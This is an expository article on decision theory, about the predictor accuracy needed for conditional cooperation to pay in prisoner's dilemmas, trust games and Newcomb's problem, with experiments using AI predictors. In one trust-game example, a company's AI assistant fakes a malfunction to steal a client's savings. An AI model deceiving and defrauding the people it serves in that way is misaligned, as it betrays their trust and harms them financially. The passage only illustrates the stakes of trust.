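# How accurate must a predictor be for conditional cooperation to pay?

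## The games, the predictor and its two kinds of error

Conditional cooperation means cooperating with another party if and only if one predicts that they will cooperate too. Philosophers and game theorists have studied it as a way out of situations where each side does better by exploiting the other, although both prefer joint cooperation to joint exploitation. If predictions are perfect, conditional cooperators cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, so cooperating is the better choice. But real predictors mistake some cooperators for defectors and some defectors for cooperators, and above a certain error rate cooperating no longer has an advantage. This threshold depends on what each side stands to win or lose.

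The predictor tries to forecast another agent's choice and acts on that forecast. The other agent is the predicted party. An agent can be both at once, as when two people try to predict each other's choices.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians working with the RAND Corporation, persuaded two colleagues to play what is now called the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners that gave the game its name. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines four payoffs: the reward R for mutual cooperation, the temptation T for defecting on a cooperator, the punishment P for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma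 when T > R > P > S.

| Row's payoff, Column's payoff | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | R, R (3, 3) | S, T (0, 5) |
| **Row defects** | T, S (5, 0) | P, P (1, 1) |

The numbers in brackets are the customary ones, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments of the 1980s. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the second tournament from the surviving program code (*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*). If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection "dominates" because it is better in both cases, but two players who both reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

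Axelrod's programs played many rounds against the same opponent, so they could reward or punish earlier moves. The winner, Tit for Tat, copied its opponent's last move. In a single round there is no earlier move to copy, so conditional cooperation has to depend on a forecast of what the opponent will do.

### The donation game

Some games can be described with two numbers instead of four payoffs. In the donation game, a player who cooperates loses c and the other player gains b, where b is larger than c. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* gives the example of two people who each produce a blood factor that the other lacks. Giving blood is a nuisance to the donor, but it benefits the recipient more than it bothers the donor.

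| Row's payoff | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | b − c | −c |
| **Row defects** | b | 0 |

As *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) points out, this is a prisoner's dilemma with T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Defecting saves exactly c, whatever the other side does. With the customary payoffs, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so no choice of b and c reproduces them, even if one rescales every payoff or adds a constant.

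Plain barter does fit. Suppose Bill and Rose each own a cap and each would rather have the other's. Whoever hands over a cap loses what it was worth to them, and the receiver gains more than that.

The game gets harder as c approaches b. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) includes simulations with b = 1 and c = 0.95. Two cooperators then earn 0.05 each, while a player who defects on a cooperator earns 1. Even a small rate of misprediction can wipe out the gain from cooperating, because that gain is so small and the gain from exploitation is so large.

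### The trust game

Here the players move in turn. A trustor decides whether to trust a trustee, who, if trusted, decides whether to honour the trust or betray it. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) traces the name "trust game" to a version by the economist David Kreps, whose payoffs are in brackets below. In the general form, the trustor gains G if the trustee honours the trust and loses L if the trustee betrays it. The trustee receives u for honouring and v for betraying, with v > u > 0.

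| Trustor's payoff, trustee's payoff | Trustee honours | Trustee betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustor trusts** | G, u (10, 10) | −L, v (−5, 15) |
| **Trustor declines** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A selfish trustee betrays, so a trustor who foresees this declines, and both forgo 10. Many laboratory experiments use a richer version by Berg and colleagues, in which the trustor sends any part of $10, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee chooses how much to return.

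The table presents the moves as simultaneous, although the trustor moves first. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) notes that the simultaneous and sequential forms are strategically equivalent. In the bottom row, the trustee never acts, so the columns describe what the trustee *would* have done if trusted. A trustor has to forecast the same thing, because it needs the answer before giving any trust.

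The stakes can be far more lopsided than in Kreps's version. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) describe Alice, who has $100,000 in savings and could let a company's AI assistant manage it. If the company deals honestly, the two sides split a $50,000 profit. If not, the assistant fakes a malfunction and steals all $150,000. In thousands of dollars, G and u are 25, L is 100 and v is 150. Alice risks 100 to gain 25, whereas Kreps's trustor risks 5 to gain 10, so Alice needs to be much surer that the other side will deal honestly.

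In the trust game, a trustor who is sure that the trustee will honour the trust does best by trusting. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who is sure that the other will cooperate does best by defecting, which earns 5 instead of 3. Conditional cooperation therefore requires the predictor to follow a rule against its own immediate interest in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in the trust game.

Philosophers have disagreed about whom a conditional cooperator should cooperate with. In David Gauthier's "constrained maximization", a player cooperates whenever the other would cooperate in response. Peter Danielson's "reciprocal cooperation" also requires that the other would defect in response to defection. Danielson's player therefore exploits people who cooperate no matter what, while Gauthier's cooperates with them. Conditional cooperation, as defined above, follows Gauthier's rule on this point.

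### Hits, false alarms and accuracy

A predictor can wrongly forecast defection or wrongly forecast cooperation, so describing its accuracy takes two numbers. The hit rate h is the probability that it forecasts cooperation when the party will cooperate. The false-alarm rate f is the probability that it forecasts cooperation when the party will defect.

| | Forecast: cooperation | Forecast: defection |
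|---|---|---|
| **Party will cooperate** | hit: h | miss: 1 − h |
| **Party will defect** | false alarm: f | correct rejection: 1 − f |

A false alarm hurts the predictor and rewards the defector who exploits it. A miss punishes someone who was going to cooperate and also deprives the predictor of a willing partner.

Discrimination, written J, is the difference h − f. It measures how much cooperating raises the chance of a forecast of cooperation, and is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for a useless one. Medical statisticians call the same quantity Youden's index and use it to grade diagnostic tests. The likelihood ratio, h/f, measures how strong a forecast of cooperation is as evidence that the player will cooperate.

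Two predictors can have the same discrimination but very different likelihood ratios. A predictor with h = 0.90 and f = 0.30 has a discrimination of 0.60 and a likelihood ratio of 3. One with h = 0.62 and f = 0.02 has the same discrimination but a likelihood ratio of 31. The second predictor turns away many more honest people, but its forecasts of cooperation are much stronger evidence that a person will cooperate.

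Accuracy, p, is the probability that a forecast is correct. When the predictor errs equally often in both directions, p fully describes it, with h = p, f = 1 − p and discrimination equal to 2p − 1. Such a predictor has a discrimination of 0.5 if it is right 75% of the time, while a coin toss has a discrimination of 0.

When the two error rates differ, accuracy also depends on the base rate, the share of the population that would cooperate, and can be badly misleading. Suppose 80% of a population would cooperate, and a predictor forecasts cooperation for everybody. It is right about all the cooperators and wrong about all the defectors, so it is 80% accurate. But h and f are both 1, so discrimination is zero, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the forecast contains no information about anyone.

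Now put the even-handed 75% predictor in front of the same 100 people. It classifies 60 of the 80 cooperators and 15 of the 20 defectors correctly, for an accuracy of 75%. By that measure it is the worse of the two. Yet suppose each predictor plays the prisoner's dilemma as a conditional cooperator, with the customary payoffs (the averages are own calculations):

| Predictor | Accuracy | Discrimination | Average payoff to those who cooperate | Average payoff to those who defect |
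|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts cooperation | 80% | 0 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Right 75% of the time, both ways | 75% | 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.00 |

Defectors always receive the temptation payoff against the 80% predictor. Against the 75% predictor, cooperators have a 75% chance of receiving 3 and otherwise receive 0, while defectors have a 25% chance of receiving 5 and otherwise receive 1, so cooperators do slightly better on average (2.25 versus 2). When a predictor is described as "80% accurate", we therefore also need to know how often it is right about defectors.

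### Whose gain?

"Accurate enough for cooperation to pay" can mean two things, depending on whose payoff one has in mind.

The incentive threshold is the predictive quality above which the *predicted party* gains by cooperating. It depends on how the forecast varies with that party's behaviour, so h and f are the right inputs, and the number of cooperators in the rest of the population does not affect the threshold.

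The trust threshold is the probability of cooperation above which the *predictor* gains by trusting. A trustor who has seen a favourable forecast needs the probability that the trustee will honour the trust, given that forecast. The hit rate is the reverse, the probability of a favourable forecast given that the trustee will honour the trust. Converting one to the other requires the base rate of trustworthiness. Where almost nobody is trustworthy, even a good predictor's favourable forecasts will include many false alarms.

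Trust thresholds also depend on more than money, so a threshold calculated from the monetary payoffs alone will be too low for many people. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe an experiment by Bohnet and Zeckhauser in which people could keep a safe 10 or accept a gamble that paid 15 or 8. Participants named the lowest probability of getting 15 at which they would accept the gamble. They demanded a higher probability when a bad outcome meant betrayal by another person than when a lottery with the same payoffs decided the outcome. Bohnet and Zeckhauser called this betrayal aversion.

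### Acts and policies

Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational person facing the 75% predictor should cooperate, even though cooperators average 2.25 and defectors 2.00. Evidential decision theory judges a choice by what it indicates about the world, so it uses the probability of each forecast given the choice. Cooperating is then worth hR + (1 − h)S and defecting fT + (1 − f)P, which are the averages in the table. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes, and the choice cannot change a forecast that has already been made. If x is the probability that the forecast was favourable, cooperating is worth xR + (1 − x)S and defecting xT + (1 − x)P. Defecting is worth more for every value of x. In the vocabulary of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, cooperating here is "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a good sign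 but does not cause anything good. The two theories also give different answers to Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about a predictor who fills a box with money or leaves it empty.

Much of this disagreement goes away if the agent chooses a lasting policy rather than a single act. Suppose the agent adopts its policy before the predictor examines it, and the predictor can detect that policy, however imperfectly. Adopting a cooperative policy then causes a favourable forecast with probability h, and adopting a defecting one causes it with probability f. A causal decision theorist evaluating the policies therefore arrives at the same two sums as the evidential decision theorist did for the acts. Defenders of the causal theory can accept this and still hold that, although it is rational to cultivate a cooperative disposition, it is irrational to perform the cooperative act when the time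 comes.

The gain from a readable policy can be large. In an example from *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, a trustor can hand over 3 euros, which then double to 6. If the trustee can commit to sending back 4, the trustor ends with 4 instead of 3 and the trustee with 2 instead of nothing.

But the commitment has to hold once the trustee has the 6 euros and would be 4 euros better off keeping everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the prisoner's dilemma asks why anyone should expect a player to carry out a visible intention once the player would benefit from ignoring it. Its most convincing setting for conditional strategies is the design of agents, where the strategy is a fixed algorithm that defines what kind of player the agent is. A human trustee's strategy is less definite. Gauthier called fully readable players "transparent", and people are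 at best translucent, so a predictor has to judge both what the trustee intends now and whether the trustee will still intend it when the money arrives.

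## Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor

In Newcomb's problem only the predicted party has anything at stake, so it is the simplest case for working out how accurate a predictor must be. The physicist William Newcomb thought of it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1 million or nothing. The player can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a very good record has already forecast this choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The player knows these rules but not the forecast.

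*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts Nozick's two ways of reasoning about the problem, both of which seem valid. Nearly all one-boxers leave with a million dollars and nearly all two-boxers with a thousand, which favours one-boxing. But the money is already in place, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whether the opaque box is full or empty. Nozick found that people "seem to divide almost evenly" between the two answers, and that many on each side thought the other side silly. Wolpert and Benford report in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010) that Newcomb himself would have taken one box; Benford had worked with him and often discussed the problem with him. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39% preferred two boxes and 31% preferred one.

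### How accurate the predictor must be

One-boxing plays the part of cooperation here, and a forecast of one-boxing is the favourable forecast. The hit rate h is therefore the probability that the opaque box is full, given that the player one-boxes. The false-alarm rate f is the probability that it is full, given that the player two-boxes. If K is the sure prize and M the possible one, the expected winnings are:

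One-boxing: hM

Two-boxing: K + fM

One-boxing has the higher expectation when hM > K + fM. Subtracting fM from both sides and dividing by M gives

h − f > K/M, or J > K/M.

If the predictor errs equally often in both directions, J is 2p − 1, and the condition becomes

p > ½(1 + K/M).

For $1,000 and $1 million, J must exceed 0.001 and accuracy must exceed 50.05%. The online essay *My Expected Value Approach to Newcomb's Problem* gets the same 50.05% by setting the two expected payoffs equal. The philosopher David Lewis had already shown a more general result in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), where the average of the predictor's two success rates, h for one-boxers and 1 − f for two-boxers, must exceed ½(1 + K/M). That average equals ½(1 + J), so his condition is the same as J > K/M and does not require the two kinds of error to be equally common.

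One-boxers' average lead over two-boxers depends only on the predictor's discrimination J, not on its likelihood ratio. The two predictors compared earlier both had a discrimination of 0.60. With h = 0.90 and f = 0.30, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $301,000. With h = 0.62 and f = 0.02, they average $620,000 and $21,000. The lead is $599,000 in both cases, although the likelihood ratio of a favourable forecast is about ten times higher in the second.

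The accuracy threshold rises quickly as the possible prize shrinks towards the sure one. The sure prize is $1,000 throughout the table, which also shows the average winnings against a predictor that is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the player makes (own calculations, except for the first row).

| Possible prize M | J must exceed | Accuracy must exceed | One-boxers' average at 90% | Two-boxers' average at 90% |
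|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 0.001 | 50.05% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| $100,000 | 0.01 | 50.5% | $90,000 | $11,000 |
| $10,000 | 0.1 | 55% | $9,000 | $2,000 |
| $3,000 | 0.333 | 66.7% | $2,700 | $1,300 |
| $2,000 | 0.5 | 75% | $1,800 | $1,200 |
| $1,100 | 0.909 | 95.5% | $990 | $1,110 |

If M is no larger than K, even a perfect predictor does not make one-boxing pay. With the usual prizes, however, the threshold is only 50.05%, so almost any real skill is enough. A predictor with that accuracy is wrong in 4,995 games out of 10,000, and an observer would need records of nearly four million games to distinguish it from a coin toss with the customary 95% confidence (own calculation).

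### What a track record shows

People usually describe the predictor by its record, for instance as having been right 90% of the time. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, use that figure to get the $900,000 and $101,000 in the first row of the table. They credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with pointing out in 1975 that such a record may not give the probability the calculation requires. A natural reading of "right 90% of the time" is that 90% of the people forecast to one-box did so, which is the probability of the act given the forecast. The calculation requires the probability of the forecast given the act, which can't be determined from the first probability alone.

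Suppose a predictor has played 1,000 games and very rarely forecasts one-boxing (own example):

| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player one-boxed** | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| **Player two-boxed** | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| **Total** | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The predictor was right in nine of its ten forecasts of one-boxing and 891 of its 990 forecasts of two-boxing, so it is 90% accurate whichever forecast it makes. But only 9 of the 108 one-boxers found a full box, so h is about 0.083. One of the 892 two-boxers found a full box, so f is about 0.001, and J = h − f is about 0.082.

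If the possible prize is $10,000, the threshold is 0.1. One-boxers then average $833 and two-boxers $1,011. A player who mistook the 90% for both h and 1 − f would have expected $9,000 from one-boxing and $2,000 from two-boxing, and so would have one-boxed, which is the wrong choice by the evidential theorist's standard. With a $1 million prize the mistake is harmless, because h − f is 0.082, still far above the threshold of 0.001. A predictor with this kind of 90% record would fall below that usual threshold only if it forecast one-boxing for fewer than about one person in 9,000.

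A player can avoid the trap by comparing the share of past one-boxers who found the money with the share of past two-boxers who did. *My Expected Value Approach to Newcomb's Problem* includes both rates in its version of the story. In 100 observed games, everyone who took both boxes found the opaque one empty, and everyone who took only the opaque box found it full. These rates still describe past players, and the predictor may be more or less accurate for someone who reasons differently.

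### The causal theorist's objection

Causal decision theorists reject the threshold. They hold that the choice cannot change the contents of the box, just as a choice in the prisoner's dilemma cannot change a past forecast. Two-boxing therefore yields K more however likely the box is to be full, and h and f do not affect the comparison. Lewis calculated the threshold as 50.05%, but he treated it as the accuracy above which the two decision theories start to disagree. He still thought it rational to take the thousand "no matter how reliable the predictive process may be".

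Schmidtz and Wright retell an example of Nozick's that shows the appeal of this view. Joe knows that his father was either Stu, who died of an inheritable disease, or Tom, who did not have it. The disease is genetically linked to a leaning towards academic life. Joe would rather be an academic than an athlete, but he notices that choosing athletics would be a sign that he is not Stu's son and will not fall ill. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis, since no career can change who Joe's father was. Causal theorists likewise hold that the player's choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box.

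One-boxers defend their choice by pointing out that they end up richer than two-boxers. Wells shows in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that the simple version of this argument is circular, because it assumes that the rational choice is the one with the highest average return given that choice, which causal theorists deny. Wells therefore considers a better version, in which the best explanation of the one-boxers' wealth is that their theory gives good advice.

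Wells answers with a case called Bluecomb, in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. Suppose that blue-eyed people happen to one-box. They get rich because of their eye colour, even though each of them gives up $1,000 every time. Wells argues that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem get rich in the same way, because they have some trait that the predictor rewards. Wells grants in a note that the comparison has a limit. People know their own eye colour, so choosing one box tells them nothing new, and evidential decision theory also recommends two-boxing in Bluecomb. In Newcomb's problem, players do not know what the predictor found, so their choice still gives them evidence about it. Bluecomb is good evidence that riches can come from opportunity, but it does not settle whether one-boxers in Newcomb's problem chose badly.

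In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis called this argument a standoff. He answered the one-boxers' taunt by saying that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He then asked whether one-boxers had to accept this excuse as fair, and tried to construct a mirror image of Newcomb's problem in which a predictor rewards whatever choice evidential theory condemns. No such problem is possible, because once the predictor convincingly announces a large reward for a choice, evidential theory recommends that choice. Evidential theorists can therefore never expect, when they choose, that a predictor has reserved the riches for people who ignore their theory, so they don't need the two-boxers' excuse and don't have to accept it.

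Later writers have tried to break the deadlock between one-boxers and two-boxers. *Two-boxing is irrational* argues that a player who is still undecided has every reason to say "if I were to one-box, I would get a million" and no reason to say "if I were to one-box, I would get nothing". But two-boxers do not have to assert either sentence. They only have to hold that taking the other box as well adds $1,000, whatever is in the first. On the causal side, Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, has a two-boxer conclude that the symptom of rationality is creating wealth over the long run rather than having it, and a one-boxer who finds a million did nothing to put it there.

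Wells goes further with a game in which evidential theorists end up poorer although everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and paying does not change the contents. A predictor forecasts whether the player will pay, then switches a light on or off by a rule that depends on both the forecast and the contents. The player may look at the light for free, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

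Paying $3,000 for a box that is available free is a waste. But once the evidential theorist has seen whether the light is on or off, paying becomes a sign of better contents in either case, and that sign is worth more to her than the $3,000. She can foresee this, so she pays $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box free, losing $1,000 on average. A causal theorist looks, ignores the light, takes the box free and gains $1,000 on average (own calculation, for a perfect predictor). If winnings are the test of a decision theory, evidential theory fails the test here, and one-boxers cannot apply it only to the game they win.

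### Choosing before the forecast

The other reply has the player choose a policy before the predictor looks. As in the prisoner's dilemma, that policy can influence the forecast. A policy of one-boxing is then worth JM − K more than a policy of two-boxing, or $799,000 with the usual prizes and a predictor that is right 90% of the time. Causal theorists would therefore also favor a policy of one-boxing when J > K/M.

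They disagree with the one-boxers again once the boxes are on the table. Readers commenting on *My Expected Value Approach to Newcomb's Problem* considered a harder version to find out how far a player should stick to a policy. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in the larger one if it predicts that the player would leave the $1,000 behind even after seeing both boxes full. A player who takes only the million gives up $1,000 they can see. The defence offered in the comments is that players should "choose globally winning strategies, not just locally winning actions".

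This differs from evidential decision theory. An evidential theorist who can see a million dollars learns nothing more about the contents by choosing, and so takes both boxes. Wells considers a version in which players may look inside the opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. If the predictor is 90% reliable, an evidential theorist who looks takes both boxes and averages $101,000, while one who doesn't look takes one box and averages $900,000. The evidential theorist would therefore pay up to $799,000 not to look. People who can stick to a one-boxing policy even with the box open do better still, because they never need to pay the fee. Wells calls their behaviour insane because by then they are leaving $1,000 behind, though whether it is insane depends on whether one judges the policy or the act.

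### A box that might still change

A causal theorist who is not certain that the choice cannot affect the opaque box does have a threshold for one-boxing. Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, models the problem as a three-step game. A "superior being" fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, the player chooses, and then, with probability q, the being observes the choice and may change the contents. (Weber writes p for this probability, but it is not the predictor's accuracy.) If the being can step in, it makes sure that one-boxers get M and two-boxers do not. Otherwise the contents stay the same. Choosing one box therefore raises the probability of a full box by exactly q, so q corresponds to J. A player who cares only about average winnings should one-box when q is at least K/M.

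With the usual prizes, a one-in-a-thousand suspicion that the choice influences the contents is enough to justify taking one box. Schmidtz and Wright reach a similar conclusion less formally. They would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no influence on the contents, and one box if they could not rule influence out. But Nozick's story rules it out, so Weber has solved a related but different problem. In Weber's game the predictor's forecasts are always correct in equilibrium, whatever the value of q, because the predictor knows the player's belief and can work out what the player will do.

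A risk-averse player has two thresholds in place of Weber's one. The q needed to one-box is higher if the opaque box started out empty and lower if it started out full, because an extra $1,000 matters a great deal to someone who would otherwise get nothing and hardly at all to a new millionaire. If the value of money to the player grows with its square root, for instance, the two thresholds are about 3.2% and 0.05%, compared with 0.1% for someone who is indifferent to risk (own calculation from Weber's formulas).

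Risk attitude also moves the threshold for ordinary forecasting accuracy. Let u be the player's utility for winnings, with u(0) = 0, and let the predictor be right with probability p in both directions. One-boxing is worth p·u(M), and two-boxing is worth p·u(K) + (1 − p)·u(M + K). One-boxing is better when

p > u(M + K) / [u(M) + u(M + K) − u(K)].

With the square-root utility, the threshold is 50.8% for the usual prizes instead of 50.05%, and 73.2% instead of 66.7% when M is three times K (own calculations). Risk aversion raises the threshold because two-boxers always get at least K. A taste for risk does not necessarily lower it. If utility is the *square* of the winnings, the threshold is again exactly ½(1 + K/M), because a gambler values the chance of winning M + K, which only two-boxers have.

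### Two games in one story

Wolpert and Benford trace the whole dispute to a gap in the problem's description. They argue that two players, whom they call Fearful and Realist, are playing different games. In Fearful's game, the predictor fixes h and f, and the player chooses how likely he or she is to one-box. In Realist's game, the predictor fixes the probability of each forecast, and the player then chooses a probability of one-boxing that does not depend on the forecast. Fearful is right to one-box in the first game, and Realist is right to two-box in the second.

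Nobody can play both games at once. If the player takes both boxes with probability ¾ whatever the forecast, forecast and choice are statistically independent, so h and f must be equal and J must be zero. The predictor cannot also have fixed h at 0.9 and f at 0.1. The player can avoid this conflict only by choosing one option with certainty, but that choice then determines how often the predictor makes each forecast, whereas in Realist's game the predictor decides this.

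Wolpert and Benford infer that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant, because the two games conflict at almost any error rate. The games do conflict, but accuracy still matters within Fearful's game. If the predictor is right 50.02% of the time, Fearful expects $500,200 from one-boxing and $500,800 from two-boxing, and should take both boxes (own calculation). A causal theorist will also deny that the story has a gap, since the forecast explicitly comes first. Wolpert and Benford acknowledge that Fearful's game treats the choice as an influence on the forecast, and that writing it as a conventional game would require the player to move before the predictor. A player who adopts a policy before the predictor examines them does move first, so Fearful's game is the right one for policies.

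### What people do

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published an early test of the problem with real stakes in 1992. They gave a bonus round to Princeton students who had just played a series of prisoner's dilemmas on a computer. They told the students that a program had analysed their earlier choices to predict their next one. One box held 20 points, and the other held 250 or nothing. The students were also told that 92% of earlier participants who took only the second box had found the points there, against 17% of those who took both. These rates are h and f in the form that Levi's objection requires, and they give a J of 0.75, far above the threshold of 0.08. One-boxing was therefore worth an expected 230 points and two-boxing 62.5, and 65% of the students took one box.

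Aoi Naito and Hirokazu Shirado (2026) ran a much larger set of experiments, with stakes that make the threshold harder to reach. Their four studies had 1,305 participants, recruited online. In the studies with real boxes, the sure prize was $1 and the possible prize $3, so the accuracy threshold is ½(1 + 1/3), or 66.7%. Some participants heard that an AI system had forecast their choice and filled the box accordingly. Others heard that a random device had filled it, which gives no reason to one-box.

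In the first study, with 200 people, the random device was a picture of a spinning wheel and the AI was a picture of a robot whose eyes followed the mouse cursor. The one-boxing rate was 41% with the AI and 26% with the wheel. The second study, with 601 people, removed the robot and varied how much contact participants had with the predictor. Some answered a language model's questions about an expensive purchase, luck and regret in a chat of eight exchanges, which ended with a message that it knew what they would do. Others went straight to the boxes. The one-boxing rate was 42% after the chat, 45% without it and 15% with the random device. The chat made no measurable difference, so being told that an AI had made a forecast was enough to raise one-boxing. Pooling the two studies, Naito and Shirado estimated that the AI multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45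 to 4.70).

Participants in the second study also estimated how often the predictor would match their own choice in 100 new games. For the AI, the average estimate was about 62%, below the threshold of 66.7%. At 62% accuracy, one-boxing is worth $1.86 on average and two-boxing $2.14, so even an evidential theorist who shared the average estimate would two-box. Some participants may have given estimates above the threshold, but one-boxers and two-boxers held similar beliefs about the AI's accuracy, which suggests that the threshold wasn't guiding their choices.

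Some participants gave reasons that fit neither decision theory. One concluded from the chat that the AI had judged them cautious and likely to take the guaranteed dollar, so they one-boxed to do the opposite of what it predicted. If that guess was right, the box was empty and the participant got no bonus. Others reasoned much as an evidential theorist would, and gave up the sure dollar because the AI was probably accurate.

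Naito and Shirado compared four statistical models of these choices. The model in which people reason only causally fitted clearly worse than the one in which they reason evidentially, using the same threshold as above. A mixture of the two fitted best, but only slightly better than the purely evidential model. The estimated weight on evidential reasoning was 0.68 with the AI and 0.44 with the random device, but both estimates were highly uncertain, and the data do not establish that the AI changed how people reasoned as well as what they believed.

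Naito and Shirado programmed the AI in the first study to predict one-boxing every time, without forecasting anyone's choice. The opaque box therefore always held $3, h and f were both 1, and J was zero. Two-boxers received $4 and one-boxers $3. The researchers put the cost of trusting the AI at between 10.7% and 42.9% of earnings. About 43% of participants in the AI conditions gave up a dollar, which was a small loss relative to the $4 they could have had, but would have been a large one if the box had been empty and the alternative had been $1.

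In the third study, 303 people imagined three everyday situations instead of the boxes. In one, a company had already used a forecast of whether an applicant would interview elsewhere to decide whether to offer them a job. The applicant then had to accept or decline another firm's interview. The AI's effect also appeared in these situations, although no money depended on the answers.

In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result after each one. For half of them the AI always predicted one-boxing, so the box was always full. For the other half it always predicted two-boxing, so the box was always empty. About half of each group one-boxed at the start. Over the five rounds, the rate stayed level among people with the full box and fell among those with the empty box. Even in the last round, though, people with the empty box one-boxed more often than people facing the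 random device had in the second study.

This decline made the AI look better than it was. Its discrimination was zero throughout because it made the same forecast for everybody, but that forecast came true more often as more people gave up and took the sure dollar. Participants' estimates of its accuracy rose by about one point a round in this group and fell by slightly more than that in the group whose box was always full. The players had adapted to the predictor, but anyone who judged it by its share of correct forecasts would have thought it was learning to predict their choices.

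## The threshold in a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, the predictor is the other player, who cooperates after forecasting cooperation and defects after forecasting defection. This player has a stake in the outcome, unlike Newcomb's predictor, who hands out money and has nothing to gain or lose. The predicted player can still compare the average payoffs of the two choices, as in Newcomb's problem, but these averages now depend on four possible payoffs.

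As in the earlier comparison of acts and policies, the averages are:

Cooperating: hR + (1 − h)S = S + h(R − S)

Defecting: fT + (1 − f)P = P + f(T − P)

Cooperating pays more when S + h(R − S) > P + f(T − P). Moving the terms around gives

h(R − S) − f(T − P) > P − S.

With the customary payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the condition becomes 3h − 4f > 1. A predictor that never mistakes a defector for a cooperator needs to recognise only more than a third of the cooperators. If it recognises every cooperator, it must recognise more than half of the defectors. Discrimination therefore has to exceed 0.33 when f is 0, but 0.5 when h is 1.

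So J alone does not settle the matter, as it did in Newcomb's problem. Take again the two predictors with a discrimination of 0.60. With h = 0.90 and f = 0.30, cooperators average 2.70 and defectors 2.20. With h = 0.62 and f = 0.02, they average 1.86 and 1.08, so cooperators have a larger lead although they earn less (own calculations). Writing the condition another way explains the difference:

J(T − P) > h(T − R) + (1 − h)(P − S).

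The left side is the value of making a favourable forecast more likely. The right side is the average payoff a player loses by cooperating once the forecast has been made, which is T − R if the forecast was favourable and P − S if it was not. With the usual payoffs, that loss is 2 after a favourable forecast and 1 after an unfavourable one, so for a given J, cooperators have a bigger lead when the predictor makes fewer favourable forecasts.

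If the predictor errs equally often in both directions, the condition becomes p(R − S) − (1 − p)(T − P) > P − S, and collecting the terms in p gives

p > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

For the usual payoffs, the threshold is 5/7, or about 71.4%. Against a predictor that is right 70% of the time, cooperators average 2.1 and defectors 2.2. *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games* (Brams and Kilgour, 2017) derives the same formula for a fallible predictor in games with two players and two choices each. The threshold in a prisoner's dilemma is always above 50% because the difference in payoff between exploiting and being exploited, T − S, is larger than the difference between joint cooperation and joint defection, R − P. The threshold approaches 100% as R falls towards P.

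### The donation game

In the donation game, R − S and T − P both equal b, and P − S equals c. The condition shrinks to hb − fb > c, or

J > c/b,

and with symmetric errors to p > ½(1 + c/b). These are the Newcomb thresholds with b in place of the possible prize and c in place of the sure one. Only discrimination matters here, because cooperating costs c whatever the forecast was.

| b/c | J must exceed | Accuracy must exceed | If h is 90%, f must stay below |
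|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.833 | 91.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 75% | 40% |
| 3 | 0.333 | 66.7% | 56.7% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 55% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 50.05% | 89.9% |

When the benefit is only 1.2 times the cost, a predictor that is right nine times out of ten is not accurate enough for conditional cooperation to pay. In the simulated game mentioned earlier, with b = 1 and c = 0.95, the predictor would have to be right more than 97.5% of the time. These results are our own calculations.

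Some prison sentences give a much lower threshold. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, uses a version in which both prisoners serve one year if neither confesses and nine years if both do. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten years. Confessing saves a prisoner one year whatever the partner does, and staying silent saves the partner nine. So b is nine years, c is one year, and the threshold is 55.6% (own calculation).

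### The other prisoner as predictor

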